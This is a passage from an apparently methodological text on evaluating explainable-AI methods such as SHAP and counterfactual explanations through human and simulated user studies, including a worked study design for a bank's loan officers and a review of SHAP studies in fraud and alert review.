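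Her features and her score don't reveal which model the bank uses. Saving has an expected score of 0.5, so her best choice is to borrow elsewhere for 0.6. A correct counterfactual explanation would tell her whether $4,000 is enough. She would save if it was and borrow elsewhere if it wasn't, for an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. The explanation would raise her expected score by 0.20, even if she reasons perfectly. The SHAP chart wouldn't raise it, because the chart is the same under both models.

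The redundancy result therefore does not cover the applicant. An explainer has to run the model, so its output can contain information about the model that she couldn't work out from her own features and score. Hullman and colleagues include recourse among the uses of their framework, but their proof applies to it only if the applicant already knows the model. Auditors and developers trying to discover what a model does are in the same position. A loan officer whose screen leaves out some of the model's features is partly in that position too, since an explanation might give her information about those features.

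### Reanalyzing two experiments

Hullman and colleagues applied the framework to two published experiments. In one, described in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had invented the rest. The model was a linear classifier that correctly classified 87% of the reviews it had not seen in training. Each arm had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. In the heatmap arm, shading marked the ten words in each review that had the largest weights in the model.

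| What workers saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

This task leaves plenty of room for improvement. Always giving the same answer scores about 0.50, and an ideal reader would do at least as well as the model, so the theoretic value is at least 0.37. Hullman and colleagues put the behavioral value of the heatmap at 0.10 and that of a random heatmap, which shaded words chosen by chance, at 0.07. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having a heatmap at all rather than from what it showed about the model.

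The likely reason is that both heatmaps made workers follow the model more. Lai and Tan report that workers agreed with the prediction on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. If workers with the real heatmap had been equally likely to agree with right and wrong predictions, they would have been correct on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71%, of reviews. They were correct on 72.5%. Following the model helped because people alone were barely better than chance. With a less accurate model, the same heatmap could have made their judgments worse.

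In the other experiment, people had much less to gain by following the model. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants worked on three tasks, including judging whether a review was positive or negative. Participants in the baseline arm saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and those in other arms also saw highlighted words chosen by the AI or by an expert. Hullman and colleagues reanalyzed the sentiment task and found that the explanations had a behavioral value of about zero.

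People working with the AI outperformed either alone in this experiment, but explanations did not significantly increase that benefit. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. The baselines may also help explain why the two experiments differ. Lai and Tan's baseline arm didn't include a confidence score, which is direct evidence of whether a prediction is correct. An explanation could improve on a prediction shown alone but add nothing once people also see the confidence score.

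The benchmarks for both tasks are less reliable than the behavioral values. Because every review is different, an ideal reader estimated directly from the data would memorize the right answer to each one. To prevent this, Hullman and colleagues group similar reviews and let the ideal reader see only the group. Grouping discards details that the real participants could see, so the benchmark is no longer a strict upper limit on their performance. The researchers advise showing people the grouped information in future studies, but this would make the task less like real work.

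#### An audit without human auditors

Hullman and colleagues also applied the framework to an audit of language models. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor sees a prompt and one model's response, and has to decide whether that model was trained on toxic comments. The explanations come from a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in words, and each explanation listed one to five of the most important features.

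Qwen3-14B also took the place of the human auditors, both with and without the explanations. The result is therefore a behavioral value for Qwen3-14B reading its own descriptions, and human auditors might use them quite differently. In the published prompts, the instruction to act as a security analyst appeared only in the version with explanations, so the explanation was not the only difference between the two arms.

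### Training an agent to take the test

A cheaper way to screen explainers is to train a machine-learning model to do the participants' task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) calls this method SimEvals. The trained model, or agent, gets the same information as a participant would, including the explanation. The researcher trains it on cases with known answers and then tests it on new ones. High accuracy means the explanation and the other information together contain enough to do the task.

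They compared agents with people on several tasks. In one, the agent had to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In another, it had to detect the fault from the study by Kaur and colleagues in which a careless repair of missing data had set many people's age to 38. For each of these tasks, the researchers also recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 per arm, who practiced on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more. The table shows the agents' accuracy in the largest version of each test:

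| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Is the fault present? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Wherever one explanation gave the agents a large advantage, people did significantly better with it too. The best explainer depended on the question. SHAP helped people find the fault, but workers who used it to predict the effect of a change did no better than chance. This is consistent with the answer key for the refused applicant's chart, where the correct answer to questions about changes is "cannot tell". LIME's coefficients are a better guide to the direction of a change because they describe the model near the case.

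LIME's near-perfect result does not contradict the redundancy proof. In the task about changes, different cases came from different models, so the agent couldn't learn one model's behavior in advance. Like the loan applicant, the agent needed the explanation to learn about the model.

In a third task, the agent had to predict a model's output. It was right every time with LIME explanations and 88.7% of the time without them. This high accuracy needs a closer look because LIME's numbers roughly add up to the model's output, so the agent may simply have read the answer off the explanation. In an earlier study of the same task, people averaged 81.9% accuracy with LIME and 70.7% without an explanation.

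People were far less accurate than the agents throughout, and the pilot studies suggest why. Workers struggled with the task about changes when it involved three or more features, so the final version used only the height and length of furniture. When the researchers explained importance scores in more detail, several workers also took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the explanation. An agent that receives only numbers could not have revealed this misreading.

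Agents can also learn to use explanations that would mislead a person. If an explainer reversed the sign of every attribution, an agent would learn to correct the signs, but a loan officer would probably believe the reversed attributions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness and stability separately, and using SimEvals to choose which explainers to test with people.

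### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person and needs no training for the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about a passage of text. GPT-5-mini saw a question, the smaller model's answer and sometimes an explanation of that answer. It then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions as follows:

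| Explanation | Change in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, according to a SHAP-based method | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential word, by the same SHAP-based method | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The choice of sentence mattered. For one of the models, Llama 3, the most influential sentence added 16.9 points, while randomly chosen sentences added 4.5. But much of the gain may have come from learning about the passage rather than the model. The published prompt does not include the passage, so GPT-5-mini had to predict answers about a text it couldn't see, except where an explanation quoted it. Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its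 own.

The results also depend on which language model makes the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama 3's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an earlier test by the same researchers, in which explanations helped both language models and 28 people. The average gain was about 31 points for the weaker of two language models and 15 for the stronger one, which could already predict many of the answers without help. A researcher could therefore double the apparent benefit of an explanation by choosing a weaker model to stand in for people.

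#### Ranking explainers

Substitutes might still rank explainers correctly even if they get the size of the benefit wrong. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which this must happen. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explainers, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from theirs. The language model will rank the two correctly if

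$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A language model that scores ten points too high with both explainers still ranks them correctly, because the errors cancel. The right order is much harder to guarantee when people would score about the same with both explainers. In one study that they tried to reproduce, people who were learning to predict blood alcohol levels scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. To guarantee the right order, the language model's two errors would have to differ by less than 2.2 points. A comparison of SHAP with a slightly modified version could easily involve a gap that small. Researchers also can't check whether the errors are close enough without knowing how people would score.

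Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with the results of five human studies. In one study, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data to improve the model. They did best with a dashboard that combined information about the data with SHAP-based feature importance and decision rules, and worse with either part alone. Twelve of the 14 language models ranked the dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. A random ranking of three dashboards has a 50% chance of correlating positively.

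*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes the more basic objection that language models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data, even though they often give the same answers as people in psychology experiments. A new kind of explanation for a bank's own software might be such a situation. Even supporters of the approach don't propose abandoning human studies. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, use language models to run experiments on a much larger scale, and see the results as an approximation that can justify running a study with people.

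Trained agents and language models are most useful for ruling out explainers before such a study. If an agent can't answer the applicant's question after seeing a thousand explanations paired with the correct answers, the explanations probably don't contain the information it needs. Even then, a loan officer might succeed by combining an explanation with information the agent didn't have, such as a payslip.

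A bank learns less from an agent's success, because it doesn't show how loan officers will react to the explanation. The random heatmap from the hotel experiment contained no useful information, so an ideal reader or a well-trained agent would have ignored it. But people became more accurate with it, apparently because it made them trust a good model more. A language model might also rely more on the predictions, but only a study with loan officers could show whether the officers' reliance would increase as much, and how many wrong scores they would accept as a result.

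## Designing the comparison with SHAP

Suppose the bank decides to run that study. Its loan officers already see a SHAP chart beside each score, and a supplier offers a counterfactual explainer as a replacement for the chart. For a refused application, the new explainer might show that the model would have approved the loan if monthly income had been $300 higher. The supplier claims this helps officers catch mistaken refusals by pointing them to an entry worth checking against the applicant's documents.

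### Choosing cases and writing down predictions

The bank should pick some applications where the claimed advantage ought to appear and others where it ought not to. A refusal with a score of 0.45 could easily rest on one wrong entry, so knowing which entry would change the decision should help. At a score of 0.05, correcting a single entry would rarely lead to approval, so the new explainer should do no better than SHAP. If it helps officers equally on both kinds of application, the gain probably has another cause, such as a clearer layout.

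Interviews can suggest what to compare. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient, but wanted counterfactuals for predictions that seemed uncertain. These are only opinions, but a study can test them.

The choice of bank matters too. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, recommends looking for critical cases, which have strategic importance for a general claim. For example, a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage studied a workplace that followed every safety rule, because damage found there would probably exist at less careful firms as well. Similarly, if the new explainer doesn't help at a bank where experienced officers have complete documents and time to check them, it is unlikely to help at banks without these advantages.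 Critical cases are hard to recognize in advance, though. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg because its urban planning was unusually strong, and realized only halfway through the study that its business lobby was too.

The bank then writes down what it expects and what would count against it:

- On refusals scoring 0.40 to 0.49, officers decide correctly at least 5 percentage points more often with the new explainer than with SHAP. A gain clearly below 5 points would refute this.
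- On refusals scoring below 0.10, there is no such gain. An equal gain there would count against the supplier's reason.
- Officers with the new explainer check the entry it names more often than officers with SHAP check that entry. If accuracy rises but checking doesn't, the supplier is wrong about how the explainer helps.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, advises researchers to register their study plans online before they start. Registration makes it harder to try one analysis after another until something looks significant. The survey also recommends a pilot study and a script for the instructions, so that nobody gives one group a hint that the others don't get.

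### Real task, real data, real users, sound inference

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for a study meant to show whether an explainer is useful in practice.

First, the study should use the real task and the organization's own measure of success. If officers can normally confirm a refusal, override it or pass it to a senior colleague, the study should offer all three options. Limiting them to confirming or overriding would hide any effect of the explanations on how often they ask for help.

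The second is real data. The bank could use loans it made before it adopted the model, since it knows who repaid them. The model would refuse some of those applicants today. The bank should keep the natural proportion of good and bad loans, because officers who see unusually many mistaken refusals may learn to override the model more than they would at work. Old loans leave out everyone the bank turned down, but using them means no applicant suffers if a bad explanation leads to a bad decision.

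The third requirement is real users, meaning people who do this job and know what a suspicious payslip looks like. The fourth is sound inference, which means enough decisions, study arms that isolate the effect of the explanation, and an analysis that reflects the uncertainty in the data. These two requirements often conflict because researchers can recruit fewer users as the expertise required becomes more specialized.

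### The arms and what each contrast isolates

A full comparison has five arms:

| Arm | What officers see | Main contrast | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The application and documents | | |
| Score | The same, plus the model's score | Data | The effect of the model |
| SHAP | The same as the score arm, plus a SHAP chart | Score | What SHAP adds |
| New explainer | The same as the score arm, plus the counterfactual | SHAP | Whether it beats SHAP |
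| Placebo | The same as the score arm, plus an uninformative explanation | New explainer | Whether the content matters |

Without the score arm, an explainer can get credit for the model's accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize an early study of SHAP for this omission. The study compared five anesthesiologists' unaided judgments with their judgments when they had both a model's prediction and its explanation, so it could not show what the explanation contributed. The score arm also matters if officers do better with the new explainer than with SHAP, but no better than with the score alone. In that case, the bank should consider showing no explanation.

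The placebo arm is less common. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies used a baseline without explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that this baseline is too easy to beat, because almost any explanation pleases people more than none. In their experiment, an assistant recommended chess moves and explained them. Some participants read explanations that told them nothing new, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others read specific reasons, such as that the move attacked the king and rook at once. Both groups were about equally satisfied.

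A placebo explanation has to look like a real one. Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds, one naming random features and the other naming irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. Officers may quickly learn to ignore details like that. The bank could instead show each officer the counterfactual from a similar application, since it would have the right length and tone. The bank should then run the model on the officer's application with the suggested change made, to check that the placebo isn't true by accident.

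*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) recommends that the comparison also include a relevant alternative that doesn't explain the model. For the bank, this could be software that highlights any entry that disagrees with the applicant's documents. If the software catches more mistaken refusals than either explainer, the difference between the two explainers matters little.

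Each arm should differ from the next in only one respect, which is harder to arrange when one explanation contains another. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of SHAP values and of a model's typical errors. Comparing the text with an arm that had no explanation would have mixed the effect of the wording with that of the numbers in it, so the study gave both arms the numbers and only one the text.

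### A fair version of SHAP

If researchers spend a year on their own explainer and an afternoon on SHAP's default chart, their results will partly reflect that difference in effort. To prevent this, the bank could ask someone who favors SHAP to design the SHAP arm, and could give both designs the same number of pilot sessions.

The study should state which SHAP variant it uses, which rows make up the background distribution, and how many there are. The background should also suit the question. An officer reviewing a refusal wants to know what separates this applicant from those the model approves, so a background of approved applicants may be more useful than one of all applicants. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) draws the background from counterfactuals for the case being explained and adds the direction in which each feature would need to change. If the supplier's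 explainer beats only the default version of SHAP, its advantage may come from being set up to answer a more useful question.

Both arms should show the same number of features, or the shorter explanation may win because it is shorter. In the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, every method showed its top six features in the same two colors. A counterfactual that changes only one entry can't be padded to six, but an additional arm can show only the top feature from the SHAP chart. Both arms should also have matching tools. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared an interactive display with SHAP and gave SHAP users input boxes for changing the variables. Without these boxes, the study would have tested whether people benefit from trying out changes.

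Both arms also need the same wording and training. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, telling people what a SHAP chart cannot show greatly improved their answers. If only one arm received this kind of training, researchers could mistake its effect for that of a better explainer.

The one good reason to use an ordinary SHAP chart is that the bank's officers may already have one. Comparing it with the new product would then show whether the bank should switch, but not whether counterfactuals are better than Shapley values.

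### Separating the method from its format

New explainers often come in a new format, and the format alone can change how people respond. For *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated several ways of presenting SHAP values for a system that analyzes clinical text. They rated all the new formats above the standard SHAP bar plots and heatmaps, and liked plots combined with written summaries best. Some of the new formats grouped the values by symptom instead of by word, which also changed the content a little, but every format used SHAP. If a study had presented a rival method with those summaries and SHAP with the standard plots, readers could have mistaken a preference for the format for a preference for the method.

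*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) compares SHAP plots with stories written from them, which changes both the presentation and what the reader learns. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds a useful middle condition, a SHAP chart with generic text, between the chart alone and the chart with text adapted to the context. The two conditions with text differ in what the text contains. But only seven people took part, and they rated their own understanding.

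Format doesn't always matter. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and written explanations in an online experiment and found what its title states. Because the effect is hard to predict, the safest approach is a two-by-two design, which presents each method in each format. The officers' accuracy might turn out like this:

| | SHAP | Counterfactual |
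|---|---|---|
| Chart | 74% | 75% |
| Sentences | 79% | 80% |

A study that compared only the SHAP chart with the counterfactual sentences would report a gain of 6 points for the new explainer. In the full table, 5 of those points come from using sentences instead of a chart, and 1 comes from the method. The bank could get most of the benefit by putting its SHAP values into words.

Suppose that SHAP in sentences had scored 74%. Sentences would then help only with counterfactuals, and the bank would need both the new method and the new format. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures the effect of removing one feature at a time. The paper examines content, format and their interaction separately.

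Detecting the average effects of method and format takes no more decisions in total than a simple two-arm study, because every decision counts toward both. Detecting an interaction of the same size between the two takes about four times as many decisions.

### What to measure

#### Outcome and time

The main outcome should reflect what mistakes cost. For fraud analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues use percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With their estimates of the costs, it is

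$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where $B$ is the total value of the legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, $F$ the value of the fraudulent ones they approved, and $L$ the value of all legitimate purchases. Each legitimate purchase counts four times because the customer's later business is worth another three times its value. Blocking one carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, partly because it attracts more fraud and may bring penalties.

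Suppose two analysts review the same ten purchases of $100, of which two are fraudulent. Each makes one mistake, so both are 90% accurate. The analyst who blocks a legitimate purchase has a regret of 80/3,200, or 2.5%, while the one who approves a fraudulent purchase has a regret of 300/3,200, or 9.4%.

The bank can weight lending decisions by profit and loss in the same way, and should report separately how many good applicants its officers refused.

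The comparison should measure time as well as outcomes, because an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read and improves no decisions makes the work worse. Passing a case to a senior colleague also takes time. Amarasinghe et al. assume that this colleague always decides correctly but needs ten minutes.

#### Correct conclusions and reliance

Questions with known answers show whether officers understand the explanation. The bank should ask them after the lending decisions, because answering them first could lead officers to read the explanation more carefully.

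Reliance is how far people follow the model. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar, distinguishes appropriate reliance from overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Different patterns of reliance can produce the same overall accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 80% of applications. Officers who always follow it are right 80% of the time and catch none of its mistakes. Officers who follow it on 90% of the applications it gets right, and overrule it on 40% of those it gets wrong, are also right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. If an explainer moved officers from the first pattern to the second, their accuracy would not change, but they would catch some mistaken refusals and introduce mistakes of their own.

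The seminar's sample design measures whether advice changes people's minds by having nurses choose which of ten patients should get the only free intensive care bed, first alone and then after seeing the model's ranking. This shows who switched, but committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem. Each clinician reviewed four cases and received advice on all but one, chosen at random, so the researchers could observe unaided decisions without asking anyone to decide twice. They also estimated how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the advice. The bank should make the same comparison, because officers who do no better than they would by always following the model add nothing to it.

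#### Confidence

Confidence is worth recording only alongside accuracy. In one experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, language models took the place of readers and judged how large a forecast's error was. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 5 between the version with the least information and the version with the most, while accuracy rose from 36% to 39%. The bank should report confidence separately for right and wrong decisions. If it rises as much for the wrong ones, the explanation is making officers more confident without helping them notice their errors.

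### Recording how officers reach their decisions

Testing the prediction that officers will check the entry named in the explanation requires more than measuring accuracy. Software can log which documents they open. The officers can also write a sentence giving their reasons immediately after each decision, as participants did in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019). Reasons given later are more likely to be reconstructions, but even immediate ones need checking against the log, because an officer who writes "income looks wrong" without having opened the payslip may be repeating the explanation.

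A few officers could also think aloud as they work. This gives the richest record, but talking slows people down and may change how they decide, so these sessions should be separate from the timed ones. Interviews at the end can reveal problems with the study. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked their analysts how they had balanced speed against correctness and how the experiment differed from their normal work. The analysts pointed out that they normally get feedback on their decisions.

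Two coders should then sort the written reasons and transcripts into categories chosen in advance, such as "checked a document" or "followed the score". They should not know which arm each record comes from, because a coder who expects the new explainer to work may see careful checking where there is none. A remark about "the long bar for savings" would reveal the arm, so somebody else should remove such phrases first. The bank can test whether this worked by asking the coders to guess which arm each record comes from.

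### How many decisions the study needs

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Researchers who do give a reason often start from a conventional "medium" effect size, as Xuan and colleagues did to arrive at 53 participants per condition. The bank can instead start from the smallest improvement that would justify switching.

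Suppose officers are right 75% of the time with SHAP and the bank wants to detect a rise to 80%. For independent decisions, the number needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.75 and $p_2$ is 0.80. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 decisions per arm.

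Decisions by the same officer are not independent, because a careful officer tends to be right more often in general. Twenty decisions by one person therefore contain less information than one decision by each of twenty people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for groups of students, which works equally well for groups of decisions. The researcher multiplies the sample size by the design effect,

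$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the bank needs about 2,130 decisions per arm. Asking each officer for more decisions helps less than one might expect:

| Decisions per officer | Design effect | Decisions per arm | Officers per arm |
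|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 2,130 | 107 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 3,760 | 76 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 6,490 | 65 |

The bank needs at least about 55 officers per arm, however many decisions each officer makes. The correlation is usually unknown beforehand, and most published values for student groups lie between 0 and 0.20. If the correlation were 0.20 and each officer made 20 decisions, the bank would need 262 officers per arm.

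Even at 0.05, five arms would take 535 officers, more than many banks employ. Larger effects take far fewer officers to detect, with a rise from 75% to 85% needing only 25 per arm. The bank can also have every officer work in every arm, so that differences in general skill largely cancel out. But what officers learn in one arm may affect their work in the next. An officer who has learned from the counterfactuals to check payslips may go on checking them when she returns to SHAP. Varying the order of the arms between officers spreads this effect across the arms but doesn't remove it.

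These figures are for a single comparison of accuracy. Each group of applications with its own prediction needs its own sample. Comparing losses in dollars usually requires a larger sample, because a few big loans can dominate the total. The bank can estimate how much larger by simulating the study with its past loans.

The analysis also has to allow for some applications being harder than others. A common model is

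$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{arm}} + u_i + v_j$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, $u_i$ represents the skill of officer $i$, and $v_j$ represents how easy application $j$ is. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more detailed version for 14,789 decisions by 1,277 people about 678 texts. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for clinicians, a model with terms for both the participant and the image fitted the data significantly better than one without them.

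#### A study with three experts

Some organizations have only three people who do the job. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend studies that collect many observations from a few participants and treat each participant as a separate replication. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and many vision experiments still use two or three observers.

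With 200 decisions per arm, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to about 86% in a single officer's results. If all three officers show a clear gain of this size, the bank has good evidence that the explainer helps these three people. If their results only agree in direction, the evidence is weak, because all three would favor the new explainer by chance one time in eight. Three people are also too few to estimate how much officers differ, so the study should report each officer's results separately and make no claim about the average officer.

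The defense of small samples works best where people respond alike and researchers can measure precisely, as in vision research. Lending decisions are noisier, and an officer can't judge the same application afresh in every arm. Researchers can solve this by assigning applications to arms at random, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did with transactions for their three analysts. But they ran the arms one after another, and they acknowledge that practice may explain some of the differences between early and late arms. Running the arms in short blocks, in a different order for each officer, would reduce this problem. A sample of three may not be a limitation for the organization if only those three people will use the explainer.

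### Fixing the verdict in advance

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, assess fidelity and usefulness separately. The bank should decide what it will do about each combination of results before it sees any of them:

| Faithful? | Task improved? | Confidence raised? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopt, if confidence rose mainly on correct decisions |
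| Yes | Yes | No | Adopt |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reject for this task, because it gives false reassurance |
| Yes | No | No | Keep SHAP or show no explanation |
| No | Yes | Yes | Do not adopt; look for the cause of the gain and warn officers who used it |
| No | Yes | No | Do not adopt; look for the cause of the gain |
| No | No | Yes | Reject as dangerous |
| No | No | No | Reject |

For the counterfactual explainer, "faithful" means that the model would approve the loan after the suggested change. "Improved" means that decisions are better than with SHAP, and the bank should adopt the explainer only if decisions are also better than with the score alone. When an unfaithful explainer improves decisions, comparing it with the placebo arm helps find out why. If the placebo works equally well, officers may have benefited from a reminder to check the documents, which the bank could give them without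 presenting it as an explanation.

A "no" in the second column also requires evidence. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that written explanations did not improve accuracy. But in the experiment on forecast errors, the estimated effect of adding the text ranged from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to raising them by almost half, so the result is inconclusive. They also used a Bayesian analysis to check whether at least 95% of the plausible effects were too small to matter. Only 34.8% were when they compared the full set of information with none of it.

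The bank can use a simpler rule. With 2,130 decisions per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy will be about 7 points wide. If the whole interval is above zero, accuracy improved. If the whole interval is below 5 points, accuracy didn't improve enough to matter. If the interval includes both zero and 5, the result is inconclusive, and the bank should collect more data or keep what it has.

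### How far the result generalizes

Peters and Carman found that 68.2% of the studies they reviewed drew conclusions about people or users in general, usually without justifying their sample size. A study at a single bank cannot support the claim that "loan officers decide better with counterfactuals", because even 500 of its officers would all be working with the same model and procedures.

The methodologist Robert Yin, quoted by the website BetterEvaluation, describes case studies as "generalizable to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes". The supplier's proposition is that a counterfactual helps when one wrong entry could have changed the decision and the officer can check it. The study supports that proposition if the gain appears on borderline refusals but not on clear ones, and if officers also check the named entry more. It would then be reasonable to expect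 a similar gain among insurance staff who review borderline claims with the documents in front of them, but not among staff without documents to check.

The study also has to rule out other causes of the gain. The placebo arm tests whether any explanation would have helped, and the two-by-two design tests whether the format was responsible. Novelty is harder to rule out, because officers may pay more attention to any new tool for the first few weeks. A longer study could check whether the gain fades.

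How much a failure or a success shows depends on how favorable the case was. Flyvbjerg argues that a claim is best refuted in cases where it is most likely to hold, and best confirmed where it is least likely to hold. If the explainer fails with experienced, unhurried officers, that counts heavily against it elsewhere, but if it succeeds with them, hurried officers may still ignore it. Even in a favorable case, one failed study can't refute a claim that an explainer usually helps. Flyvbjerg compares refutation to finding one black swan, which disproves the claim that all swans are white, but suppliers rarely claim that an explainer always helps.

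Yin's remedy is replication, since similar results from other cases make a claim much stronger. After the explainer succeeds under good conditions, the next case should test it under less favorable ones, such as at a bank whose officers have two minutes per application.

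## Four studies of SHAP in fraud and alert review

Between 2019 and 2026, four groups of researchers tested whether SHAP helps people review cases that a model has scored or flagged for risk. None found that it made reviewers significantly more accurate. The studies differ in who took part, how many of the cases were fraudulent and how the researchers counted mistakes. Those choices changed some of the conclusions, even between two studies of the same three fraud analysts.

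### Students checking a model's predictions

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, used simplified tasks and mostly students. In its first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted that people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model used five census features. Each student judged ten predictions twice, first from the person's details and the model's confidence score, then with a SHAP chart added.

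The students were right 59% of the time before they saw the chart and 61% afterward. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, indicated that the true difference was less than 5 percentage points in either direction. That is better evidence of no effect than a nonsignificant result would be. But the test treated the 978 answers as independent, although they came from about 100 students judging the same ten people. The students had also committed to an answer before they saw the chart and may have been reluctant to change it.

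The students also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale for five other cases with SHAP and five without. The average was 4.8 with SHAP and 4.7 without. However, Weerts and colleagues first dropped two of the SHAP cases because they had taken significantly less effort than the others. Those cases may simply have been easier to judge, but if the charts made them easier, dropping them removed the benefit that the test was meant to detect.

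In the second experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, checked a 13-feature model's predictions of whether pupils would pass mathematics. One group saw SHAP charts for some of the pupils, and the other group saw them for the rest. Again there was no significant difference in accuracy, but the estimate was very imprecise. A chart that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions could have had any effect from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

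The charts did affect what people thought about. Participants explained each answer in writing. For one pupil, SHAP gave the number of absences a value of 0.08, which is large for this dataset. Of the 29 people who saw that chart, 11 mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. Weerts and colleagues found a similar shift for four other pupils out of 14.

Students in the first experiment used the charts to adjust the model's score. One group thought a score was too low because SHAP attributed it mainly to a capital gain, which they expected to raise the score. So the charts drew attention to particular features but did not make people right more often. A likely reason is that the chart for a false alarm highlights the same evidence that caused the model's error.

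### Fraud analysts with a half-fraudulent sample

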